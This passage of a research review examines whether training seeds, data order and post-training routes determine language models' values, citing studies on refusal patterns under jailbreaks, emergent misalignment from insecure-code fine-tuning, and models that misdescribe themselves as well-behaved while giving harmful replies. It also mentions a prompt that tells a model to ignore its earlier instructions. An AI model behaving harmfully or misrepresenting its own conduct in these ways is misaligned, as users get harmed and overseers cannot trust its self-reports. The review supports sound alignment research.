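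They began with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks classified more than 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly at every starting scale. But on new images, average accuracy ranged from 85 per cent at the smallest scale to less than 59 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread.

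Other recipes made a large difference. The table gives the spread in percentage points.

| Training recipe | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A well-tuned standard recipe reduced the spread to zero at a batch size of 128 and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent. The recipe used a high learning rate, momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the training images.

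Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is a poor measure of how much of the starting point remains. For a weight penalty, the better measure is the penalty's strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The two-weight example shows why, because each step shrinks the difference between the weights by 2 per cent, which is twice the penalty's strength times the learning rate. In the image experiments with batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when this measure was 0.94 and below one point when it was 4.7.

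Without a penalty, SGD has only a weaker effect of this kind, from its finite steps and random batches. At the low learning rate, 5,000 passes added up to only about 0.012 on the corresponding measure. Das and colleagues derive these measures from simple models and don't claim to have proved that they hold for real networks.

The results support Hubinger's suggestion that developers can partly choose how path-dependent training is. With the same network and photographs, the spread was 26.5 points under one training recipe and zero under another. Before dismissing the starting weights as irrelevant, one therefore needs to know the optimiser, the learning rate and the penalty.

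Even a spread of zero shows only that the scale of the starting weights did not affect average accuracy. It does not show whether the particular random numbers mattered, or whether the models gave the same answers to individual photographs.

There is also evidence that language models keep traces of their random seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random sequences of tokens to untrained models with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, a single token out of about 50,000 was ranked most likely to come next for 10.2 per cent of the longest sequences. With another seed, a different token was ranked first most often. They found that such biases persist through extensive training and can be used to identify models that differ only in their starting weights. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that a model's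 text can be used to identify the training run that produced it, even when only the seed differs. A lasting bias towards certain tokens is not a value, but it shows that training need not erase every effect of the seed.

### Changing one weight early on

Das and colleagues changed the scale of all the starting weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested much smaller changes. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies and slightly altered the weights of one. They finished training both with the same batches in the same order, so any further divergence came from the alteration.

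To find out whether the finished copies were in the same bowl, Kwok and colleagues blended the two copies' weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the loss rises along the straight line between two networks, a ridge separates them, which the researchers call a barrier.

In a ResNet-20 trained on the same collection of photographs, changing a single weight at the start caused a barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect when made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the starting scale, produced any barrier. Similarly, in the landscape with two bowls, a small push affects where the ball ends up only when it is near the ridge. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the early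 sensitivity.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two copies were the same network with its neurons in a different order, which would make the barrier unimportant. Reordering the neurons to match didn't lower the barrier. They also found that larger and earlier alterations made the networks' internal representations less alike. They conclude that the functions probably differ, but say a better matching method might lower the barrier.

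The finished copies performed similarly despite the barriers between them, which is compatible with Das and colleagues' finding that scale had little lasting effect on accuracy under a good recipe. A network's starting point can still affect which bowl it ends in, even when training has removed the start's effect on performance.

Post-training starts from a base model, so sensitivity during fine-tuning is more relevant to the question about values. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining didn't always increase stability. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when OLMo models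 were fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

None of this shows that a small early change would alter a model's values. Das and colleagues measured the accuracy of image classifiers, and Kwok and colleagues measured loss barriers between two sets of weights. Models in different bowls might both prefer candour to flattery. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton report in *Same features, different encodings* that networks trained along two different paths learned the same features on three simple tasks, although their encodings differed in efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

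Two models with no barrier between them might still have different values, since networks in the same bowl can give different answers to individual inputs. A direct test would be to change a few weights in one copy of a language model early in training, finish training both copies, and compare their choices on a broad set of questions about honesty and flattery.

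## Do runs that differ only by chance end with the same values?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. It compared 150 models to see whether training twice on the same data produces models that refuse the same harmful requests. Two models trained on the same data differed almost as much in which requests they refused as two models trained on different data.

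### 150 models and what they refuse

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models with up to a billion weights. It covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own rules for filtering, removing duplicates and mixing sources. For each recipe, it has three pretraining runs on 100 billion tokens that differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

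Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training: demonstrations, some of them about safety, followed by DPO. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models (25 × 3 × 2). Each model then replied 20 times to each of 3,212 deliberately difficult harmful requests, and another program classified which replies were refusals. This gave each model 3,212 rates, one per request, showing how often it failed to refuse.

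The researchers measured how closely two models' lists correlate. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly from request to request, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Because 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would score below 1. To correct for this, the researchers divided the raw correlation by

$$\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b},$$

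where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, estimated by comparing half of a model's replies with the other half. If two models had a raw correlation of 0.76 and each had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected figure would be 0.80.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| A data recipe, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
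| Neither a data recipe nor a pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest between models from the same pretraining run, lower between models that shared only the data, and lowest between models that shared neither. Matching models by their pattern of refusals found the other copy of the same pretraining run, from among all 75 runs, every time. With only fifty randomly chosen requests, it did so 98 per cent of the time. The same kind of matching identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model in only 24 of 50 attempts.

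A correlation doesn't measure how often a model refuses overall. Two models' refusal rates would correlate perfectly even if one model's rate were exactly ten percentage points lower on every request. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the overall rate separately by splitting its variance across the 150 models.

| Source of variance in the overall rate | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
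| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data explains much of why models trained on one recipe refuse more often than models trained on another, but the run explains much of why a particular model refuses one request and accepts a similar one. The intervals are wide and overlap, so it is uncertain even whether the data explains more of the refusal rate than the run does. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4 per cent of the time.

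### How far the result reaches

The experiment measured refusal of difficult requests, which is only one of the many tendencies that people call values. All the models tended to refuse the most obviously harmful requests, so chance may mostly decide borderline cases, and a firm preference for candour over flattery might vary less between runs.

The models are also small, with at most a billion weights, and closely related, since all of them come from DataDecide. None went through reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues found that, with one recipe, replacing the safety examples with other public ones left the gap between copies of one run and separate runs almost unchanged, at 0.178 against 0.175. They also found the gap in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

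The automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average rate of failing to refuse at 0.528, which an audit of its labels lowered to 0.278. These errors affect the comparison between models less than they affect the rate itself. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each reply. By those labels, copies of one run still agreed more closely than separate runs, by 0.156, though the interval was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

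Pretraining doesn't always matter more than later training. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected the models' answers to set tasks more than changing the pretraining seed did. However, measures of bias in the same family of models shifted with the pretraining seed.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed explains the pattern of refusals. They pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order, so only the hardware, software and rounding could differ.

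Models built on the repeats matched the original at 0.844 (0.835 to 0.853). The figure should have been about 0.985, as it is for copies of one run with this recipe, if the seed fixed the pattern, and near 0.814, the average for separate runs on the same data, if the seed made no difference. Sharing a seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap. A change of hardware doesn't explain the shortfall, because the two repeats ran on the same kind of chips with the same software and still matched each other at only 0.851.

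The seed controls both the starting weights and the data order, so the researchers also separated the two. They trained two more base models, each with the starting weights of one DataDecide run and the data order of another. Models that shared only their starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only their data order. Models that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

Oddly, the whole seed adds a little, although neither half adds anything detectable. One possible reason is that two runs with the same weights and data train identically until rounding separates them, whereas runs that share only half the seed differ from the first step. The small advantage could also be luck. All the repeats copy a single base model, and the intervals account for the choice of requests but not the choice of base model.

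With ordinary software, a developer who records the seed has therefore recorded very little of what made the run distinctive. The OPEN-1B software also fixes the rounding, so the seed would be enough to reproduce the run. Even then, no one could infer the pattern from the seed without training the model.

### What chance leaves to explain

Suppose two models have the same data, seed and post-training, yet one refuses a request and the other accepts it. Both had the same objective, so it can't explain the difference. The remaining candidate is small differences in how the chips rounded numbers, which training can amplify. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers, where changing one weight early in training made training runs diverge.

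In principle, there is an actual-sequence explanation. Someone with exact replay software could change one rounding error in the first hour, train the model again and find that it now accepts the request. But citing that rounding error is unhelpful, because changing any of so many others could also have led to a different result. The particular molecule in Jackson and Pettit's cracked vessel hardly mattered for the opposite reason, that almost any other would have led to the same crack. A full list of rounding errors would cover trillions of sums, and no one could tell from it what the refusal depends on.

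This is awkward for the view that history always matters. The pattern clearly depends on the run, as that view predicts. But Gould wanted an explanation in which each stage made the next one possible, like the steps by which Lenski's bacteria evolved to eat citrate. Nobody has found such stages here, and there may be none.

The base model helps explain part of the pattern of refusals. Reordering the post-training examples on the same base model barely changes which requests the finished model refuses, while switching to a different base model changes the pattern a good deal. The order of the examples is therefore nearly irrelevant to the pattern once we know the base model, though it matters more to the overall refusal rate. If two models share a base model, we can predict one's pattern from the other's, even if nobody can say why that base model came out as it did.

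We can also explain how much runs vary without explaining how any one of them ends. In Beatty's simulation of genetic drift, for example, the populations' small size explains why they diverged so much. Model size might similarly affect how much training runs vary, but the experiment on refusal showed no clear trend. Separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.784 with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with a billion.

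### Do larger models agree more?

Predicted words give clearer evidence about size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token at 4,662 places in ordinary text. Their measure of disagreement between two models $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

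$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero only if the models give every token $s$ the same probability. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Unlike a correlation, this measure also registers a difference in confidence between two models that rank the words in the same order.

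Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and disagreement between runs hardly changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the runs become much more alike, because they all learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they move sharply apart as they begin to use the surrounding words.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

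Surprisingly, while the runs move apart, each one's predictions keep getting closer to the true probabilities of the text. This can happen because there are many ways to be partly right. One run may learn to use context in recipes before it does so in news reports, and another may do the reverse. If every model predicted the text perfectly, they would all have to agree, which is the best argument for expecting pretraining to converge. The smallest models never got close to perfect prediction, and they finished about as far apart as they had started.

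Agreement also depends on the word. Runs came to agree on common words and grammatical ones such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than before training. Runs differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on grammatical words. Opinions and judgements depend heavily on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so agreement on the average token could hide disagreement on the words that express values. The study covered only English text and models far smaller than those in commercial use.

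Van der Wal and colleagues saw a related pattern in the PolyPythias' answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to 0.5 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak came from all the models picking the same wrong answers. Results on their gender bias tests, which are closer to measuring values, varied widely between seeds, but they attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias.

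Some stages of learning do recur from run to run. If a sentence about Mary and John in a shop breaks off at "John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that models with 160 million weights go through an early period of preferring "John". This period appeared in all nine further PolyPythias runs they checked, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights. So chance may change many of a model's final answers without changing the order in which it learns some of its abilities.

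### When a run goes wrong

The fifty PolyPythias runs include two outliers, both at the largest size, from seeds 3 and 4. Their loss jumped suddenly during training and their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics about its weights, such as their overall size and spread, and grouped the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through these states in order, while the two outliers fell back into earlier ones. The outliers also began to deviate long before their test scores fell. (Seed 3 is one of the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used, which may have made their largest models look less alike.)

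Nobody would say that these two runs had learned to value wrong answers, but it is harder to say what a failed run has learned to value when it behaves selfishly. This happened in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), where Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on games in which each player gains by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.

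Models from several families all became greedy when trained to maximise only their own points, even though some had begun by cooperating. Piche and colleagues then added a term to the training rule to account for how the other player was doing. If a model had been doing well lately, the term reinforced actions that helped its partner, and if it had been doing badly, the term discouraged those actions. With this rule, a model with seven billion weights learned in most runs to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. In a separate test, removing the term made the model greedy again in all three runs.

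The rule therefore explains why most runs cooperated when none did without it, but not the exceptions. Of eight seeds, two ended at the score for constant defection in a game about dividing coins, two never rose above that score in a game about dividing several kinds of item, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical fault. The probabilities a model gave to its words when it generated them drifted from the probabilities used to update it, which made the updates worse. The model's language then deteriorated until it often failed to follow the required format. It needed more attempts to generate usable replies, which left time for fewer updates.

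Whether such a run produced a different value depends on the model's choices. A model that claims all the coins whenever it can, however the game is worded, has a value in the sense used here, because its choices are stable, even if a fault caused them. A model that can no longer write a valid offer hasn't chosen anything. An average score can't separate these cases, since a broken player and a greedy one can earn the same score. We would need to read the replies, check that the model still follows instructions, and see whether its greed persists in a new game.

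Claims about convergence also depend on how researchers treat failed runs. If they discard every run that ends in defection as unstable, the rest will agree perfectly only because the others were removed. It is safer to identify failures by something other than the value in question, such as a jump in the loss or malformed text. By that standard, the two PolyPythias outliers clearly failed. Some of the greedy runs probably did too, but then researchers should conclude that stable runs learned to cooperate, and still report the two in eight that didn't.

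### Does narrow harmful training spread every time?

Experiments on emergent misalignment test a model's general values more directly. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, and find that it behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated this with 12 open models, using two seeds for nearly all of them. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A large model trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

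Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for good conduct. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one for every model that showed a clear effect with at least one seed. Where the gap could easily be due to chance, it also gives the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the kind of code made no difference.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
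|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B as consistently misaligned, because the effect passed the usual threshold of p = 0.05 with both seeds. The other three models in the table passed with one seed, but the figures don't support the conclusion that chance decides whether a model turns bad. Llama-3.1-70B missed the threshold by only 0.001 with its other seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89, so the difference of 0.95 between its seeds has a standard error of about 1.4 and could easily be noise. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two "consistent" models, has the largest difference between seeds in the table.

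The strongest evidence that the seed has a real effect comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the study classes as unaffected. Training on insecure code lowered its score by 0.33 with one seed and raised it by 0.37 with the other. By the same rough calculation, those results are about 2.8 standard errors apart. One such gap among 11 models is only modest evidence, and it could come from the copies trained on secure code.

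Seeds also affected when misalignment appeared. With one seed, Qwen3-235B still had no significant misalignment at step 24 of 40, while with the other, the last checkpoint without it was step 12. A developer who stopped both runs at step 24 would have found one misaligned model and one apparently sound one, although both runs later reached similar scores. The checkpoints show that this is an example of Saphra's point about runs that differ only in speed.

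Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and chance seems to affect the size of the change more than its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five seeds for each of several fine-tuning set-ups. The models became substantially more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case the final harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

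Other researchers have looked for factors that matter more than the seed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer one narrow fine-tuning task towards a better-behaved solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. But they could predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning began. That fits the experiment on refusal, in which the base model largely determined the pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Two data sets that look equivalent to a developer may therefore differ more in their effects than two seeds do.

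A single misalignment score could also hide differences like those Chang and colleagues found in refusals. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct in models trained on 13 data sets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Those models differed in more than their seeds, but the similar totals for Qwen3-235B's two seeds, 1.02 and 1.21, don't show whether one run became deceptive and the other violent.

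## Do different training routes to the same value leave the same model?

Different training routes to the same value often leave different models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on survey opinions, models that all ended up leaning towards Democratic answers differed greatly in how easily that lean could be reversed. The researchers halved the last change that training had made to each model's weights. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched 1 per cent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones. Those that had first learned to lean Republican switched 59 per cent.

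These models had different histories by design, which makes them a better test of developers' choices than runs that differ only in their seed.

### Eleven mixtures and five routes

Liu and colleagues used 200 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide people by education and 104 that divide them by religion. They trained on half of each set, using 25 rewordings of each question, and mixed the two groups' answers in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. A 70 per cent Democratic mixture had 1,750 examples with the Democratic answer and 750 with the Republican one.

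The researchers then post-trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion weights, by five routes built from demonstrations, DPO and GRPO. In DPO, the mixture sets how often each group's answer counts as the better one. In GRPO, the researchers draw target answers at random in the chosen proportion. The model answers each question eight times, and training reinforces the replies that match the target.

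The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, and on the party questions a higher score means a more Democratic model. If a model trained on a 70 per cent Democratic mixture scores 0.88, it has amplified the lean by 18 points. The table gives the average amplification on the party questions used in training. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Route | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
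| Demonstrations only | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Demonstrations, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Demonstrations, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Demonstrations, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Demonstrations, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

Swapping the last two stages raised the Llama model's amplification from almost zero to 17 points, but it also changed which method received the skewed data.

Chance had a smaller effect. Liu and colleagues repeated all five routes on the party questions with two more seeds, and the typical spread in the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and route. The gap between the two orders was well above that range for Llama (0.17) and Qwen (0.12), but OLMo's gap of 0.04 could be chance. The seeds varied only the post-training of a fixed base model, and that kind of change barely affected the pattern of refusals in Chang and colleagues'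 experiment. Separate pretraining runs might have differed more.

### Can later training remove an earlier preference?

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to make eleven versions of Llama, with scores from 0.00 (entirely Republican) to 0.99 (almost entirely Democratic). They then trained each version further on every mixture.

A second round of demonstrations could remove any of these preferences. All eleven versions reached a score of 0.5 at some final mixture between 40 and 60 per cent, however they had started. DPO preserved much more of the earlier preferences. On balanced data it left the models close to their initial scores, and a strongly Republican model needed a clear majority of Democratic examples to reach 0.5. When DPO and then GRPO followed the demonstrations, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions did not reach 0.5 at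 any final mixture. But the versions on that longer route had received the old mixture in two stages rather than one, so there was more earlier training to reverse.

Training on demonstrations may have erased more history partly because it used larger steps, so it is too early to conclude that demonstrations are inherently better at this. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate forty times higher for demonstrations than for DPO or GRPO. In Das and colleagues' image classifiers, higher learning rates removed more of the influence of the starting weights.

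A preference can also survive because GRPO compares eight replies to the same question. If all eight are identical, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that gives the Republican answer 99 per cent of the time will give it eight times in a row on $0.99^8$, or 92 per cent, of attempts. This is close to the absorbing state in the toy example of candour, where a reply that never occurs can never earn a reward. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the weak amplification when GRPO follows DPO, since DPO makes models give their preferred answers with very high probability, which leaves GRPO few differing replies to compare.

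### Which stage sets a model's values?

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training, and concluded that training on demonstrations causes most of the change in those stances. For instance, the rise of 0.38 in neutral answers on immigration was essentially complete after 9 per cent of the demonstration stage.

Training on two popular sets of comparisons then usually changed the stances much less. But on climate change, PPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20, and SimPO, a method like DPO but without a reference model, raised it by 0.27.

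Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the comparisons had little effect on the model's values because the better and worse replies usually took the same side and differed only in tone or length. So they built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive reply as better, DPO raised a three-billion-parameter model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing reply as better, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the demonstrations had made opposing replies unlikely.

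In the standard recipe, demonstrations set the values only because of what the later data contained and how the later methods used it. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalizes movement away from the reference model. Reducing that penalty allowed more movement.

Neither study shows how much pretraining contributes. Bhatia and colleagues didn't examine it. The base models used by Liu and colleagues couldn't yet take the test properly, because they chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of questions, whatever it was.

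### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of an earlier stage of training in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model scores replies so that reinforcement learning can favour the good ones. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on people's preferences. Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-token answer by its score.

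Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about individual agency. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about individual agency. An earlier comparison found the same split between "love" and "freedom" in two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

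The difference was already present in the pretrained models, before any instruction or preference training. Gemma 2 gave higher probabilities to words about relationships, and Llama 3.2 to words about agency. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings, and report that the difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are a narrow measure of values, and the comparison covers only two families of base model. Still, because the training was identical, it's hard to see what besides the pretrained models could explain the difference.

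This is a problem for the claim that the narrow objective explains a model's values, because the reward model supplies the reward. Two developers who use the same preference data but start from different base models end up with different rewards, so an explanation that cites the reward already includes some of the effects of pretraining.

How much a finished model keeps from its earlier training still depends on the training that follows. Liu and colleagues repeated their training on versions of the three models that had already learned to follow instructions. When they used demonstrations alone, changing the starting model altered the agreement score by only 0.02 on average. The difference was larger after DPO or GRPO.

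### The same lean, held differently

The comparisons so far concern routes that lead to different values. To test whether similar values can hide different histories, Liu and colleagues made 297 versions of the Llama model, all trained on the party questions. They classed a version as Republican if it scored below 0.4, Democratic if it scored above 0.6 and neutral in between, both after the first stage and at the end. Then they tried to overturn each version's lean in five ways:

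- Halve the update: keep only half of the change to the weights made by the last stage.
- Retrain: train the model on 40 examples with the other side's answers.
- Endorse: add to the prompt that, for instance, most people give the other side's answer.
- Override: tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and pick that answer.
- Steer: push its internal activity towards the other side while it answers.

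The flip rate is the share of a model's answers on its preferred side that switch to the other side's majority answer. The table covers the two-stage versions that ended up Democratic.

| Lean after the first stage | Versions | Halve the update | Retrain | Endorse | Override | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 20 | 1% | 26% | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Neutral | 15 | 13% | 29% | 9% | 39% | 30% |
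| Republican | 8 | 59% | 37% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A simplified example helps explain the result of halving the update. Suppose one number represents a model's political lean, with −1 for Republican and +1 for Democratic. A model that starts at −1 and ends at +1 received an update of +2, and halving that update returns it to 0. A model that was already at +1 needed no update, so it stays at +1. Real weights are more complicated, but the test does show where the lean came from, which the final answers don't.

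The three groups also differ in their final training method. None of the models that switched from Republican to Democratic had GRPO as the second stage, because GRPO never produced that switch. But the pattern holds within each method. When the second stage was DPO, halving it flipped 1 per cent of answers in models that had started Democratic, 17 per cent in those that had started neutral and 94 per cent in those that had started Republican. When the second stage was a second round of demonstrations, the figures were 2, 7 and 38 per cent.

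The demonstrations are the most instructive case because a second round could remove any earlier preference. The first round then had almost no effect on the survey answers, but it still affected how much of the model's lean would survive a change to its weights.

With prompts, however, the versions that had started neutral were the easiest to override, at 39 per cent, while those that had started Republican hardly moved. A model that changed easily when researchers edited its weights could therefore still resist a user's prompts. Liu and colleagues found that models with a clear preference after the first stage, in either direction, were generally harder to override with prompts. The neutral versions may have been easier to override because their first stage taught them both answers to the same questions, so either remained easy to bring out, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

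### How far the test can be trusted

These flip rates come from one model with eight billion weights and questions about one attribute, party. A coarser comparison on party questions gave a similar result for all three models. Halving the last update flipped 2 or 3 per cent of answers where later training had kept a clear first preference, and 32 to 38 per cent where it had changed that preference. The effect of steering, however, varied between models.

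The categories are also broad. A version that scored 0.62 and one that scored 0.98 both count as Democratic, and the first may well be easier to flip simply because it is nearer the boundary. Ruling this out would require comparing models with the same score, and preferably the same answers to each question.

More basically, the models may not have learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in place, the relationship between the training mixture and the agreement score usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers. Values are supposed to be stable across situations, so a preference that depends on the order of the options is a poor candidate for one. Ordinary instruction-tuned models have a milder form of the same weakness, since reversing the options also changed their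 answers more than rewording the prompt did.

### Equal scores that hide differences

Two other results from the experiments come closer to comparing like with like. One concerns how sure the models were of their answers. The agreement score counts only a model's most probable answer. Suppose one model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, with the rest going to the Republican answer. Both count as Democratic. Liu and colleagues measure confidence as

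$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and $k$ is the number of options. For these two models, $C$ is about 0.03 and 0.53.

After training on balanced data, models from all five routes generally scored near 0.5. But their average confidence was below 0.25 after demonstrations alone, about 0.7 when DPO followed, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. A score near 0.5 can come from a model that is unsure about most questions, or from one that is firmly Democratic on half of them and firmly Republican on the rest.

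The other result comes from distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the answers of another, the teacher. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teachers with opposite leans. They matched teachers across training routes, so that those with the same lean scored within 0.1 of one another. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for opinions about public issues. Smaller models then trained on the teachers' answers.

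The students nonetheless picked up some of the lean. On the survey questions, students of Democratic-leaning teachers scored higher than students of Republican-leaning ones, and the education and religion experiments gave similar results. The effect was small. Average gaps between students ranged from 0.015 to 0.056 on the questions the teachers had trained on, compared with 0.63 between the teachers. The students may have picked up some of the lean through a habit of choosing certain option numbers, but it also appeared when the teachers wrote out solutions to mathematics problems.

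The gap was largest for students whose teachers were trained with demonstrations and then GRPO, and smallest for those whose teachers were trained with demonstrations and then DPO. Teachers with nearly equal scores therefore passed on their lean to different degrees. Only the opinion training was repeated with other seeds, not the distillation, so the ranking of the routes may be partly due to chance. The transfer itself is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared for every route, kind of task and student model.

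### Similar harm, opposite self-descriptions

Models can also behave alike towards users but differ in what they say about themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the replies.

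Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice gave at least one harmful reply to between 87 and 93 per cent of the questions. When asked to choose between a description of a well-behaved AI system and one of a misaligned system, they said the misaligned description fitted them in at least 96 per cent of trials. Weckauff and colleagues say these models have a coherent persona.

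A model trained on harmful legal advice was about as bad, giving harmful replies to 92 per cent of the questions. The rate was 97 per cent for a model trained on harmful security advice and 65 per cent for one trained on insecure code. All three chose the well-behaved description every time. Weckauff and colleagues call this pattern an inverted persona. They also showed the insecure-code model one of its own replies beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own reply 97 per cent of the time if the reply was harmless, but only 14 per cent if it was very harmful.

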